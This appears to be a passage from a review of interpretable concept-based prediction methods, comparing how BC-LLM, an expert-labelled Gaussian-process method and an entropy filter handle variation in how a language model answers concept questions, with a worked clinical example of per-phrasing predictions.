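Feng and colleagues prove that with enough data BC-LLM settles on the concepts that predict best, even if the language model proposes poor candidates. But the proof assumes that the answers to each question are fixed. If the language model answers "yes" to "elderly" only for people aged 80 or over, BC-LLM will find the best set of concepts given that definition, and its probabilities won't show that people use the word differently.

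Averaging over sets of concepts accounts for question wording only indirectly. Two phrasings of a question count as two concepts, and both can appear in the final collection of sets. In a test with simulated outcomes, several versions of a question about smoking shared the probability because the data could hardly distinguish them. Averaging over such sets works a little like averaging over wordings, with more weight for phrasings that predict well, but it does not show for which patients the phrasings disagree.

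The language model in BC-LLM may also return a probability when it is unsure. When asked whether a picture of a dog in rainbow-coloured wings showed vibrant feathers, it answered 0.5 and explained that the wings had no real feathers. Such answers can alert a reviewer, but they also bring back some of the risk of leakage.

The method in *Concepts Worth Having* estimates uncertainty about the human answer. Debole and colleagues collected expert concept labels for up to 340 images per collection and spread them to similar images with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns an estimate and its uncertainty. With labels for 7% of the bird photographs, the estimated probabilities were off by about 0.02 on the researchers' calibration measure, compared with 0.21 to 0.80 for three methods without expert labels. Because the final predictor learns from estimates of the experts' answers,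 an expert's later corrections should fit its weights better. The method labels images without questioning a language model, so it avoids variation in wording but does not measure it.

Yu and Zhao take a simpler approach and use entropy to drop questions whose answers look random. As they define it, entropy is highest when half the texts get a "yes", so this filter would also remove a clear question with a base rate of 50%. Repeating or rewording the question would distinguish it from one with random answers.

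To account for differences in wording, a researcher can keep the answers to each phrasing separate, fit the predictor to all of them, and compute one prediction per phrasing. Suppose two of five phrasings of "Is the patient elderly?" get a "yes" for someone who lives alone and has kept every appointment. With the original weights, the prediction is 62% for those two phrasings and 27% for the other three, an average of 41%. A nurse who sees the range as well as the average can tell that the prediction depends on a single unsettled answer, and which answer to check.
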